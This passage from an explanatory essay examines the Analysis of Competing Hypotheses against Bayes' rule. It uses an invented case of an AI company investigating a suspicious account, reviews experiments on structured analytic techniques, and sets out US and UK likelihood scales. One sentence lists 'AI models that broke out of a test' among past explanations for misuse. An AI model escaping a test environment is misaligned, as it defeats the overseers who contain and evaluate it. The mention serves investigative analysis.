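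Heuer lets analysts choose their own marks for the table. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version with ratings from -2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), where 0 means neutral or not applicable. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks first. Suppose hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, -2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, -1}. A scores -2 and B scores -1, so B ranks first, even though four of the five items strongly support A and only one supports B, weakly.

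Heuer gives positive ratings so little weight because an analyst can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, while clear evidence against one is much rarer. Good, Shrager and colleagues (2004), in *ACH0*, built this scoring into a computer program with Heuer's help. Users can also double or halve an item's effect according to its quality, so a -2 from an excellent source counts as -4.

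### One case, scored two ways

Suppose an AI company finds an account that has been probing other companies' servers. The investigators consider three hypotheses: the user is an authorized tester (H1), an intruder with their own account (H2), or an intruder with a stolen key (H3). Their evidence is that the user claims to have authorization (E1) and that the targets are nine unrelated organizations (E2).

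Under ACH, E1 is consistent with all three hypotheses, since intruders make such claims too. E2 is consistent with both kinds of intruder, but few testers work for nine unrelated clients at once, so the investigators rate it -2 against H1, the authorized tester. H1 therefore ranks last with a score of -2, while the other two hypotheses score 0.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence. It starts with the prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the results add up to 1. For H1, in symbols:

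P(H1 | E) = P(H1) × P(E | H1) ÷ [P(H1) × P(E | H1) + P(H2) × P(E | H2) + P(H3) × P(E | H3)]

P(E | H1) means the probability of the evidence given H1, and P(H1 | E) means the probability of H1 given the evidence. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative:

| | H1: authorized tester | H2: intruder, own account | H3: intruder, stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Probability of E1 (claims authorization) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
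| Probability of E2 (nine unrelated targets) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Result after E1 and E2** | **0.46** | **0.40** | **0.13** |
| Probability of E3 (login from a new country) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Result after E1, E2 and E3** | **0.16** | **0.28** | **0.56** |

For H1, the first two items give 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072. The products for H2 and H3 are 0.063 and 0.021, and the three products add up to 0.156. Dividing 0.072 by 0.156 gives 0.46, so H1, which ACH ranked last, is the most probable of the three hypotheses.

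The investigators still shouldn't conclude that the user is innocent. H2 and H3 together have a probability of 0.54, so the user is slightly more likely to be an intruder than a tester. That sum matters more for a decision about banning the account than which single hypothesis is most probable.

Then the investigators find that someone logged in from a new country just before the account's usage changed (E3). This is much more probable if someone stole the key, so the probability of H3 rises from 0.13 to 0.56. If they rate E3 as -2 for H1, -1 for H2 and +2 for H3, the ACH scores become -4, -1 and 0, which put the hypotheses in the same order as Bayes' rule. ACH can therefore rank hypotheses correctly when the evidence is strong enough, but the investigators can't tell from the scores that H1 still has about a one in six chance of being true.

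The case also shows a risk in Heuer's fourth step, where he suggests merging hypotheses that the evidence can't separate. After E1 and E2, only their priors separated H2 from H3. Investigators who merged them then might not have looked for the login that suggested a theft, and might have treated the key's owner as the attacker.

### Base rates and discarded support

ACH ranked the tester hypothesis (H1) last after E1 and E2 because its score leaves out base rates. In this example, testers are four times as common as intruders. If the three hypotheses had started out equally probable, H1 would have fallen to 0.10 after those two items, and the ranking would have been correct. An analyst who relies on the score alone is in effect assuming equal starting probabilities.

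Heuer allows assumptions in the table, so an analyst could add a row saying that most such accounts belong to testers. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a forum post that compares Heuer's table with Bayes' rule, does this in its own example. But a scale that stops at -2 would give an intruder hypothesis much the same rating whether testers were ten times or ten thousand times as common as intruders.

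A team could estimate the base rate from its own closed cases, but it would have to check how it chose them. If it opens a case only when an account has attacked many unrelated targets, the base rate among its cases already reflects E2. Applying E2 again would make the user look guiltier than the evidence supports.

The rule against counting support can also change which hypothesis leads. E1 is weak evidence, since testers are 1.5 times as likely as intruders to claim authorization. An analyst using ACH would probably rate it as consistent with every hypothesis and delete it. Without E1, Bayes' rule gives 0.36 for the tester and 0.48 for the intruder with their own account, so including it puts the tester ahead. In Mandel and colleagues' example, if each of the first four items is twice as probable under A as under B, together they favor A by 16 to 1. The fifth item would have to favor B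 by more than that to reverse the ranking.

Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Most hypotheses in intelligence are about particular situations, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single observation rarely refutes them. For example, nine unrelated targets make an authorized tester less likely, but the account could belong to a consultancy with nine clients. If the evidence would be impossible under a hypothesis, Bayes' rule also eliminates that hypothesis, because it multiplies the hypothesis's probability by zero.

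### What "consistent" means

In ACH, analysts judge how consistent the evidence is with a hypothesis, but the method doesn't define "consistent". Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that some analysts may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Others may just judge how well the two seem to match.

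These readings can lead to opposite ratings. Suppose the only evidence were the login from a new country. The login is twelve times as probable with a stolen key as with an authorized tester (0.6 against 0.05), so an analyst using the first reading would rate it as much more consistent with theft. But testers are much more common than stolen keys, so given the login, the probability of a tester is 0.47 and that of a stolen key is only 0.35. An analyst using the second reading would therefore rate the login as more consistent with a tester.

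A commenter on the forum post thought this ambiguity was not too serious, because "compatibility" naturally suggests the first reading. Analysts who agree on that reading still have to decide how improbable the evidence must be to score -1 or -2. The login is improbable both for a tester (0.05) and for an intruder with their own account (0.1). If an analyst scores both -2, the table won't show that the login favors the intruder by two to one.

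The hypotheses in an ACH table also don't compete in the way the name suggests. When one becomes more probable, the others should become less so, but the procedure doesn't check that their probabilities add up to 100 percent. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), turned Heuer's Iraq table into a map of arguments that software could evaluate. One of the four outcomes accepted all three hypotheses at once. Dstl concluded that ACH seems to assess hypotheses side by side but essentially independently.

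### Repeated evidence and missing explanations

Suppose an automated alert mentions the nine targets, a language model's summary of the alert repeats them, and an analyst enters both in the table. The ACH score for H1 goes from -2 to -4, although the summary added no evidence. Careless use of Bayes' rule misleads just as badly. If the analyst counts E2 twice and leaves out E3, the probability of a tester falls from 0.46 to 0.11, and the probability of an intruder with their own account rises to 0.67.

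Bayes' rule handles this correctly if the analyst asks how probable the second item is given both the hypothesis and the first item. An accurate summary of the alert would mention the nine targets whoever the user was, so the probability of that mention is about 1 under every hypothesis, and adding it doesn't change the results. Karvetski and Mandel note that ACH gives no guidance on such cases, and they cite an experiment in which ACH users tended to treat perfectly correlated clues as independent.

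Neither method can find an explanation that nobody listed. The invented case left out the possibility that the account belongs to a reseller with many customers, several of whom are testing their own employers' systems. Suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 0.05, which lowers the tester's from 0.80 to 0.75, and that the three items of evidence would have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 if it were true. After all three, the reseller is the most probable explanation at 0.45, and the intruder with a stolen key is at 0.31 instead of 0.56. The earlier calculation divided all the probability among three hypotheses, so it gave no sign that a better one was missing.

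Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so he recommends brainstorming in a group. Investigators of AI misuse can also draw hypotheses from past cases, such as resellers, stolen keys and AI models that broke out of a test.

### The defense that ACH is a guide to thinking

A defender of ACH can reply that its purpose is to expose an analyst's reasoning, and that these criticisms treat it as a probability calculator. Heuer calls the count of negative marks a rough ranking and writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Good and colleagues call ACH "at best a guide to thinking" and argue that analysts seldom have the information needed for a full probability calculation.

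ACH seems useful for understanding disagreements between analysts, even if its scores are inaccurate. Heuer (2007), in *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, reported that many CIA users liked it best for this. In the dispute over GTG-1002, for example, Tiffany Saade's doubt that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model would occupy one cell of the table, so the two sides could argue about it without revisiting the working hours and the choice of targets. In the invented case, the table would show that the low score for H1 depends entirely on E2, which might prompt a colleague to ask about consultancies.

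But Heuer also claims that ACH makes analysts more accurate. The chapter calls it "proven" and says it "increases the odds of getting the right answer". In 2007 he said ACH would have prevented US analysts' failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests. The analysts had assumed they would see any preparations. With ACH, he argued, they would have listed the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations and found it very hard to refute.

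Listing that hypothesis might well have helped. But the missing hypothesis is easy to identify in hindsight, and a hypothesis about concealment is hard to refute whether or not it is true. In a misuse case, the hypothesis that a state agency is imitating a criminal gang fits almost any evidence, so it would collect few negative marks and rank high under ACH. If the imitation is perfect, the evidence is equally probable whether the actor is the agency or a real gang, so under Bayes' rule the odds between them remain the ratio of their base rates.

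Heuer's advice for analysts who disagree with their own table also weakens his claim about accuracy. He tells them to add the factors they left out, so that the table reflects their best judgment. But a score adjusted to match what they already thought can't correct them, and if they accept the original score instead, its faults carry over into their conclusion. Any gain in accuracy therefore has to come mainly from the other steps, such as thinking of more explanations and looking for evidence against the one they favor.

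### Repairs

The simplest fix is to ask, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Heuer's chapter includes this question as an option, and a UK Ministry of Defence handbook quoted by Mandel and colleagues tells analysts to ask it. Rough answers can be enough, because only the ratios within a row affect the result. An analyst who can't choose between 0.5 and 0.7 may still be able to say that an intruder is several times as likely as a tester to attack nine unrelated organizations. This question solves only part of the problem, because analysts also have to start from a base rate, count the evidence that favors a hypothesis, and group items that share an origin.

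Turning the ACH score into a percentage doesn't fix its problems. Good and colleagues' program has an option that multiplies a hypothesis's score by a fixed number for each inconsistent item. At medium weight, the number is 0.85 for a -1 and about 0.72 for a -2. The program then rescales the scores to add up to 100 percent. With E1 and E2, it would give the tester 27 percent and each kind of intruder 37 percent. Nobody estimated these percentages from the case, though they look like probabilities, and they still leave out the base rate. Good and colleagues say this is not a true Bayesian model.

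The inputs to Bayes' rule may also be guesses, so analysts should try several values. If the probability that an authorized tester would have nine unrelated targets is set at 0.1, the probability that the user is an authorized tester is 0.46 after the first two items. It falls to 0.30 if the input is 0.05 and rises to 0.63 if the input is 0.2. An investigator who reported only 0.46 would hide how much the answer depends on one uncertain number, and calling the supposed clients would help more than further calculation.

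An analyst can add a "none of these" column to allow for explanations missing from the list. The column is hard to fill in because an unspecified hypothesis doesn't predict any particular evidence. A comment under the forum post suggests learning from experience how far to adjust the probabilities of the listed hypotheses. For example, if a team found that its list had missed the right explanation in one of every ten old cases, it could start by reserving about 10 percent of the probability for that possibility.

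Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) discuss a more elaborate fix that combines ACH with subjective logic, a formal system that represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. It can distinguish an analyst who has good evidence for even odds from one who has no idea. However, analysts may find the calculation hard to follow, and Good and colleagues warn against trusting a "black box".

Theory can't show whether any of these versions makes analysts more accurate, because people may put poor estimates into a correct formula. In a talk in December 2009, Heuer said that US intelligence agencies had tested structured techniques only by using them, which he considered inadequate. But he doubted that tests of accuracy would be practical, partly because intelligence judgments are hard to score and partly because the techniques work best in groups. The blog post *Heuer: How To Fix Intelligence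 Analysis With Structured Methods* (2010) replied that researchers such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had already made progress in measuring accuracy, and that a proper study would cost very little compared with the $75 billion a year spent on US intelligence. Experiments on ACH since then have had mostly discouraging results.

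## Do structured techniques make analysts more accurate?

Most experiments on structured techniques test ACH on invented cases. They give little reason to think ACH makes analysts more accurate, although it may help them notice which evidence matters. Applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' probabilities after they have finished has worked better.

### A test on 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a course in ACH before the experiment, and the rest took it afterwards.

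Each analyst worked alone on the same invented case. A captured man belonged to one of four tribes, and the analysts had to give the probability of each. They knew each tribe's share of the region's population, 12 characteristics of the man, such as the languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume he wasn't lying.

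Bayes' rule gives the correct answer if the clues are independent. The last column shows what the answer would be if the four tribes were equally common.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | If all tribes were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

Mandel and colleagues measured error as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. It was 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.14). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2-point decrease in error with ACH to an 11-point increase, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

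Both groups did badly. Random answers would have had an error of 0.33, but an analyst who ignored the clues and just repeated the tribes' population shares would have had an error of only about 0.10. One problem was that the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100 percent, averaging 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the control group. When the analysts were asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100 percent in both groups.

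The ACH group was much better at judging how useful each clue was. Its ratings correlated with the clues' real usefulness at 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But the ACH users who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly, whereas in the control group better ratings went with smaller errors. Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH focuses analysts on one piece of evidence at a time and then gives them only a crude sum for combining the pieces. They had not predicted this result and want the test repeated.

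### What the analysts did with the technique

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so their results help explain the first experiment but do not independently confirm it.

Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 in the control group. The last column of the table shows that an analyst who ignored the shares but did everything else perfectly would have picked Acanda, the least likely tribe. Even so, the two groups picked the right tribe about equally often (9 of 25 with ACH and 8 of 24 without). Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

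ACH did encourage some good habits. In the ACH group, 23 analysts considered all 12 clues and 15 checked how much their conclusion depended on particular assumptions. In the control group, 17 considered all the clues and only one checked this dependence.

But few of the ACH users followed the method fully. Five counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as Heuer recommends, while 19 also counted the evidence for it. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

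The experiment therefore tested a botched version of ACH, as a defender of the method could point out. But these analysts had just finished a half-day course and had the steps in front of them, so analysts in a busy office would probably not follow the method more closely. Dhami and colleagues also cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions.

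The control group's instructions are a better reason for caution, because they required analysts to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Fourteen of these analysts also drew a table much like Heuer's without training. The experiment may therefore understate the difference between ACH and unguided work.

Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. This seems right for scoring evidence. But the experiment can't show whether ACH helps analysts come up with hypotheses, because the case also came with a complete list of them.

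### Tests with other methods and vaguer evidence

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure that takes people through Bayes' rule in steps. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with overlapping evidence, and ACH made their probability estimates break the rules of probability more often. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users became even more likely to count two clues as separate evidence when the researchers made the overlap between them more obvious.

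Karvetski and Mandel wanted a more realistic test, since analysts rarely get exact percentages. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with Admiralty Code grades. Participants first gave the probability they attached to each term and grade, so the researchers could work out what each person should have concluded from their own reading of the evidence.

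The cases had no correct answers, so this experiment measured coherence rather than accuracy. ACH brought no clear benefit on any measure:

- The two probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but in both groups they usually came to more. The average excess was 13 to 21 points, depending on the case.
- Some cases were mirror images of each other, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped. People's answers to the two versions differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
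- Both groups were too cautious. After the researchers corrected the totals, people's probabilities were on average 13 points away from 50 percent. By their own reading of the evidence, they should have been 33 points away.

ACH users also gave weight to reports that were as likely to be wrong as right. Such reports should not favor either hypothesis, but they shifted the ACH scores about a third as much as perfectly reliable reports did.

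The participants were not analysts, and the ACH group learned the method from a single slide and instructions within the task. The results therefore apply more to new staff given a checklist than to experienced users of the method.

### Does ACH reduce bias?

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Experimenters usually test for this bias by presenting evidence that favors one hypothesis, then evidence that does not, and measuring whether people change their minds.

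Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with 24 people. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants with no experience of analysis but not among experienced ones, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. It did not seem to make either group more willing to switch hypotheses. The participants were divided among four conditions, and some of the control group already knew ACH, so the results are uncertain both where ACH appeared to help and where it didn't.

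Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario. ACH also did not stop people from giving evidence too much or too little weight because of when it appeared. In a legal setting, Maegherman and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH table.

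Researchers have also tested the table's layout by itself. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university a case in which anyone who counted only supporting evidence would choose the wrong hypothesis. Most people made this mistake when they read the evidence as text or in Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses across the top, but most avoided it when the hypotheses ran down the side. Perhaps it is easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis along a single line. This is one result from a mostly young and female group, but an investigator can easily switch to this layout.

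The same researchers gave similar cases to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, none of whom were asked to use ACH. About two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. If many analysts don't have the bias, a technique that corrects it can't improve their judgment much. However, the researchers had already marked each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and bias could also affect how analysts make those marks.

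Using ACH in a group does not remove confirmation bias. Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed the bias, but it was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether the method helped, but it does suggest choosing a team whose members start with different beliefs.

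### The favorable evidence

The best-known early experiment supported ACH. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared ACH with less formal approaches in a paper published in January 2000 and found that it had significant advantages. Later experiments on accuracy have not found this advantage.

Coulthart (2017) reviewed the research on 12 structured techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted because the earlier experiments were small, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy. They also consider the results inconclusive at best, and cite Lehner's finding that ACH helped only people without experience.

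Other favorable evidence comes from a 2016 pilot study for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which Artner, Girven and Bruce compared intelligence reports that used structured techniques with others that did not. The reports that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. This is useful to a reader, but the study did not show that the judgments were more often right. The analysts who used the techniques may also have had more time or broader questions to answer.

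Some researchers think the problem is rigidity rather than structure. *Flexible versus Structured Support for Reasoning* (Stromer-Galley et al., 2021) argues for tools that analysts can use as they see fit instead of a fixed series of steps. This would suit the British analysts, most of whom dropped the steps they disagreed with. But the researchers were trying to improve the quality of reasoning rather than accuracy.

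*Individuals vs. BARD* describes a much more ambitious system, developed by one of four academic teams that IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid to build software for structured reasoning in groups. A group using BARD maps out what causes what and assigns probabilities, and the software does the calculations. Groups that used it did far better on probability problems than individuals with ordinary office software. This is the strongest result in favor of structure, but the BARD users also worked together and had special training, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the structure.

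### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers disagree partly because they look at different outcomes. A technique can reduce bias without improving accuracy, for example if the analyst's first guess was already right, or if the technique introduces a new error such as ignoring base rates. It can also produce a clearer and broader report that reaches the same wrong conclusion. In Mandel and colleagues' experiment, ACH improved judgments about the evidence but not about the hypotheses, so a reviewer could call it a success or a failure depending on which result they chose.

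Gustafson defends structured techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, saying that they make analysts spell out their reasoning, challenge their assumptions and examine alternatives. That may be reason enough to use one when a colleague has to check the work, but it does not justify telling a reader that a conclusion is more likely to be true because the analyst used ACH.

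The evidence on accuracy and coherence is mostly negative. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers seven articles on six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for judgment and may harm it, although parts of it might help. This literature is small, and much of it comes from overlapping teams. David Mandel, for example, is an author of both the review and several of the experiments. The overlap doesn't make the results wrong, but more tests by people with no stake in the dispute would be useful, as would some by supporters of ACH.

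*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, which Mandel wrote with Philip Tetlock in 2018, argues that a poor structured technique may be worse than none, and that analysts who work without one do not necessarily rely on flawed intuition. It disputes a view that Mandel and colleagues often heard from intelligence professionals, that there was nothing to lose by using such techniques. The experiments don't prove that ACH does harm, since most of the differences in accuracy were small or uncertain. But ACH takes time that an investigator could spend gathering more evidence.

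### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the 50 analysts' answers after the fact. They first made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100 percent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so subtracting 5 points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. This is the smallest change that fixes the total. Dividing each number by the total is simpler and worked slightly better in this experiment.

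They then averaged the corrected answers across analysts. The table shows both steps for the suspicious account from the previous section, after all three pieces of evidence. The analysts' answers are invented.

| | Authorized tester | Intruder, own account | Intruder, stolen key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1, original | 30% | 50% | 70% | 150% |
| Analyst 1, divided by 1.5 | 20% | 33% | 47% | 100% |
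| Analyst 2 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Analyst 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| **Average of the three** | **17%** | **31%** | **52%** | **100%** |
| Answer from Bayes' rule | 16% | 28% | 56% | 100% |

Correcting the total reduces Analyst 1's average error from about 17 points to 6. The average of the three analysts' estimates is off by about 2.5 points, because Analyst 2 overestimated the chance of a stolen key while the other two underestimated it. If all three had made the same mistake, averaging would not have removed it.

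In the experiment, correcting the totals reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further to 0.09, 61 percent below the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help further.

The 61 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging reduced the error by a comparable amount when Mandel and colleagues applied the same steps to random numbers. The average of many random answers approaches 25 percent for each tribe, which has an error of only about 0.13 because it avoids extreme mistakes. The combined answer of all 50 analysts was only about as good as giving each tribe's population share as the answer. Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, since including more analysts brought the four tribes closer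 to the correct order, which did not happen with random numbers.

In a separate experiment, Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from correcting and averaging judgments. The averaged judgments were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the gap grew as the researchers averaged more people's judgments. This may be because a shared procedure leads people to make the same errors, which averaging doesn't cancel out.

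### Recalibration and training

Some analysts are consistently too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found this in strategic intelligence forecasts and showed that they could remove much of the problem by making the probabilities more extreme. One common formula for this is:

new probability = pᵃ ÷ [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

Here p is the original probability, and a is a number above 1, chosen based on how earlier forecasts turned out. If a is 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent, while a forecast of 50 percent stays the same.

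Adjusting analysts' estimates to be more confident helps only if the analysts are too cautious, and makes their errors worse if they are already overconfident. A team therefore needs a record of its past judgments and their outcomes before it recalibrates its estimates.

Training can improve the original judgments. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysis* (2015), Mandel taught intelligence analysts to turn probabilities into counts and arrange them in a tree. The earlier table of a million accounts used the same idea. Karvetski and Mandel report that only 53 percent of the analysts consistently chose the hypothesis to which they had given the higher probability before the training, and 83 percent did afterwards. The analysts became more consistent on problems that supplied all the numbers, but this gain may not carry over to cases in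 which they have to estimate them.

*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers four years of IARPA's forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of real political events around the world, and the organizers scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. Training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by a modest 6 to 11 percent, but it took less than an hour, and the questions were much closer to real intelligence work than those about the tribes or the graffiti.

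### The disputed prediction market

A prediction market is another way to combine judgments. Participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability. US intelligence agencies ran such a market on a classified network, with points instead of money.

For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and posted them on a prediction market. Since the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The market's probabilities were on average 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than the probabilities estimated from the reports.

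*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) reanalyzed the data using Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on yes-or-no questions.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
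|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The five readers, each working alone, were about as accurate as the market. Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own opinions and their estimates of what the reports implied, and argued that they had not managed to put those opinions aside. If so, Stastny and Lehner had not really measured the accuracy of the reports.

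In *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that some correlation was inevitable because both numbers were forecasts of the same events. To estimate the bias, they compared each reader's interpretation with the other readers' opinions as well as the reader's own. They concluded that readers' own opinions explained only about 12 percent of the variation in their interpretations. They also argued that a report's accuracy depends on what its readers understand, whatever its authors meant.

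Lehner and Stastny's reply is fairly convincing about the size of the bias, but it doesn't explain why lone readers matched the market. The data therefore don't show that a market beats a capable individual who states a number. They do suggest that much of an analyst's judgment is lost by the time a reader interprets the report, since the reports as readers interpreted them were about as accurate as answering 50 percent every time.

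### What carries over to misuse cases

None of these experiments involved AI misuse. Most gave people a complete list of hypotheses, along with evidence that nobody had planted, and several supplied the exact probabilities. Someone investigating a suspicious account has none of these advantages.

The best reason to keep part of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is that it makes investigators list their own explanations. They may then think of a reseller or a stolen key. The experiments could hardly detect this benefit because they gave participants the list. There is also some evidence that comparing each clue with every hypothesis helps people see which clues are useful. But there is no good evidence for scoring each hypothesis by adding up the clues against it, so an investigator can draw the table and leave out the score.

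Investigators are likely to neglect base rates even more in misuse cases. Most of the British analysts who used ACH overlooked base rates that were printed in front of them, and a misuse investigator has to find them first. Writing down a rough base rate before looking at the evidence would help. A company can estimate how many flagged accounts belong to security testers, but it will have much less evidence about how often a certain kind of attack comes from a state.

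Analysts can correct the total for any list of mutually exclusive explanations, but they should leave some probability for explanations missing from the list. If a team reserves 10 percent in the example above, Analyst 1's corrected answers become 18, 30 and 42 percent.

Averaging is also easy to adopt, because two or three investigators can write down their probabilities before they discuss the case. As with a second review of an alert, it helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, so at least one should work from the original logs instead of a shared summary. Even then, a suspect who plants false evidence can mislead them all in the same way.

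## How should a report state likelihood and confidence?

Investigators who have agreed on a probability still have to convey it to the people who will act on it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Cuban exiles about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The memo's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion.

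### Two official scales

Intelligence agencies try to prevent such misreadings by assigning each likelihood term a range of probabilities. ODNI gives analysts two sets of terms for the same seven ranges. British analysts use the probability yardstick in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets analytical standards for the UK government.

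| US terms (ODNI) | US range | UK term (PHIA) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
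| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The two scales are similar, but a probability of 42 percent is "unlikely" on the American one and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which has no term for exactly 50 percent. Other organizations' scales differ more. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists scales on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent (NATO) or 66 to 100 percent (the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel). A company that shares its findings abroad should therefore say which scale it uses.

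ODNI discourages analysts from mixing its two sets of terms, since readers could reasonably think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. PHIA expects analysts to explain any probability wording that isn't on the British yardstick. A scale also makes it harder for analysts to avoid a judgment. For example, PHIA advises against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a probability without giving one.

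### Why "likely" can go with low confidence

Suppose two analysts each estimate a 70 percent chance that a suspicious account belongs to a reseller. The first has seen 10 similar accounts, 7 of which belonged to resellers. The second has seen 100, of which 70 did. Each then sees five more, none of which belongs to a reseller. The first analyst's estimate drops to 7 out of 15, or 47 percent, but the second's only to 70 out of 105, or 67 percent. Both were right to write "likely" at the start, but the first should have added that confidence was low.

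Confidence depends on more than the number of past cases. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They must also explain the sources of any remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. In a hacking case, for example, they might explain that the victim has not yet shared its server records.

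Likelihood and confidence are harder to keep apart than these definitions suggest. A critique from the US National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, points out that the same factors affect both. According to the critique, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but combining "almost certainly" with low confidence is nonsensical. An analyst with weak evidence should stay closer to the base rate. If the base rate itself is extreme and well documented, as with the share of innocent users in a large customer base, the analyst has good grounds for an extreme likelihood and should say so.

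The same critique found that agencies disagreed about what each confidence level required and that "moderate" seemed to have become the default. It also considered replacing confidence levels. Until someone replaces them, an analyst's reasons for a confidence level are probably more useful to the reader than the level itself.

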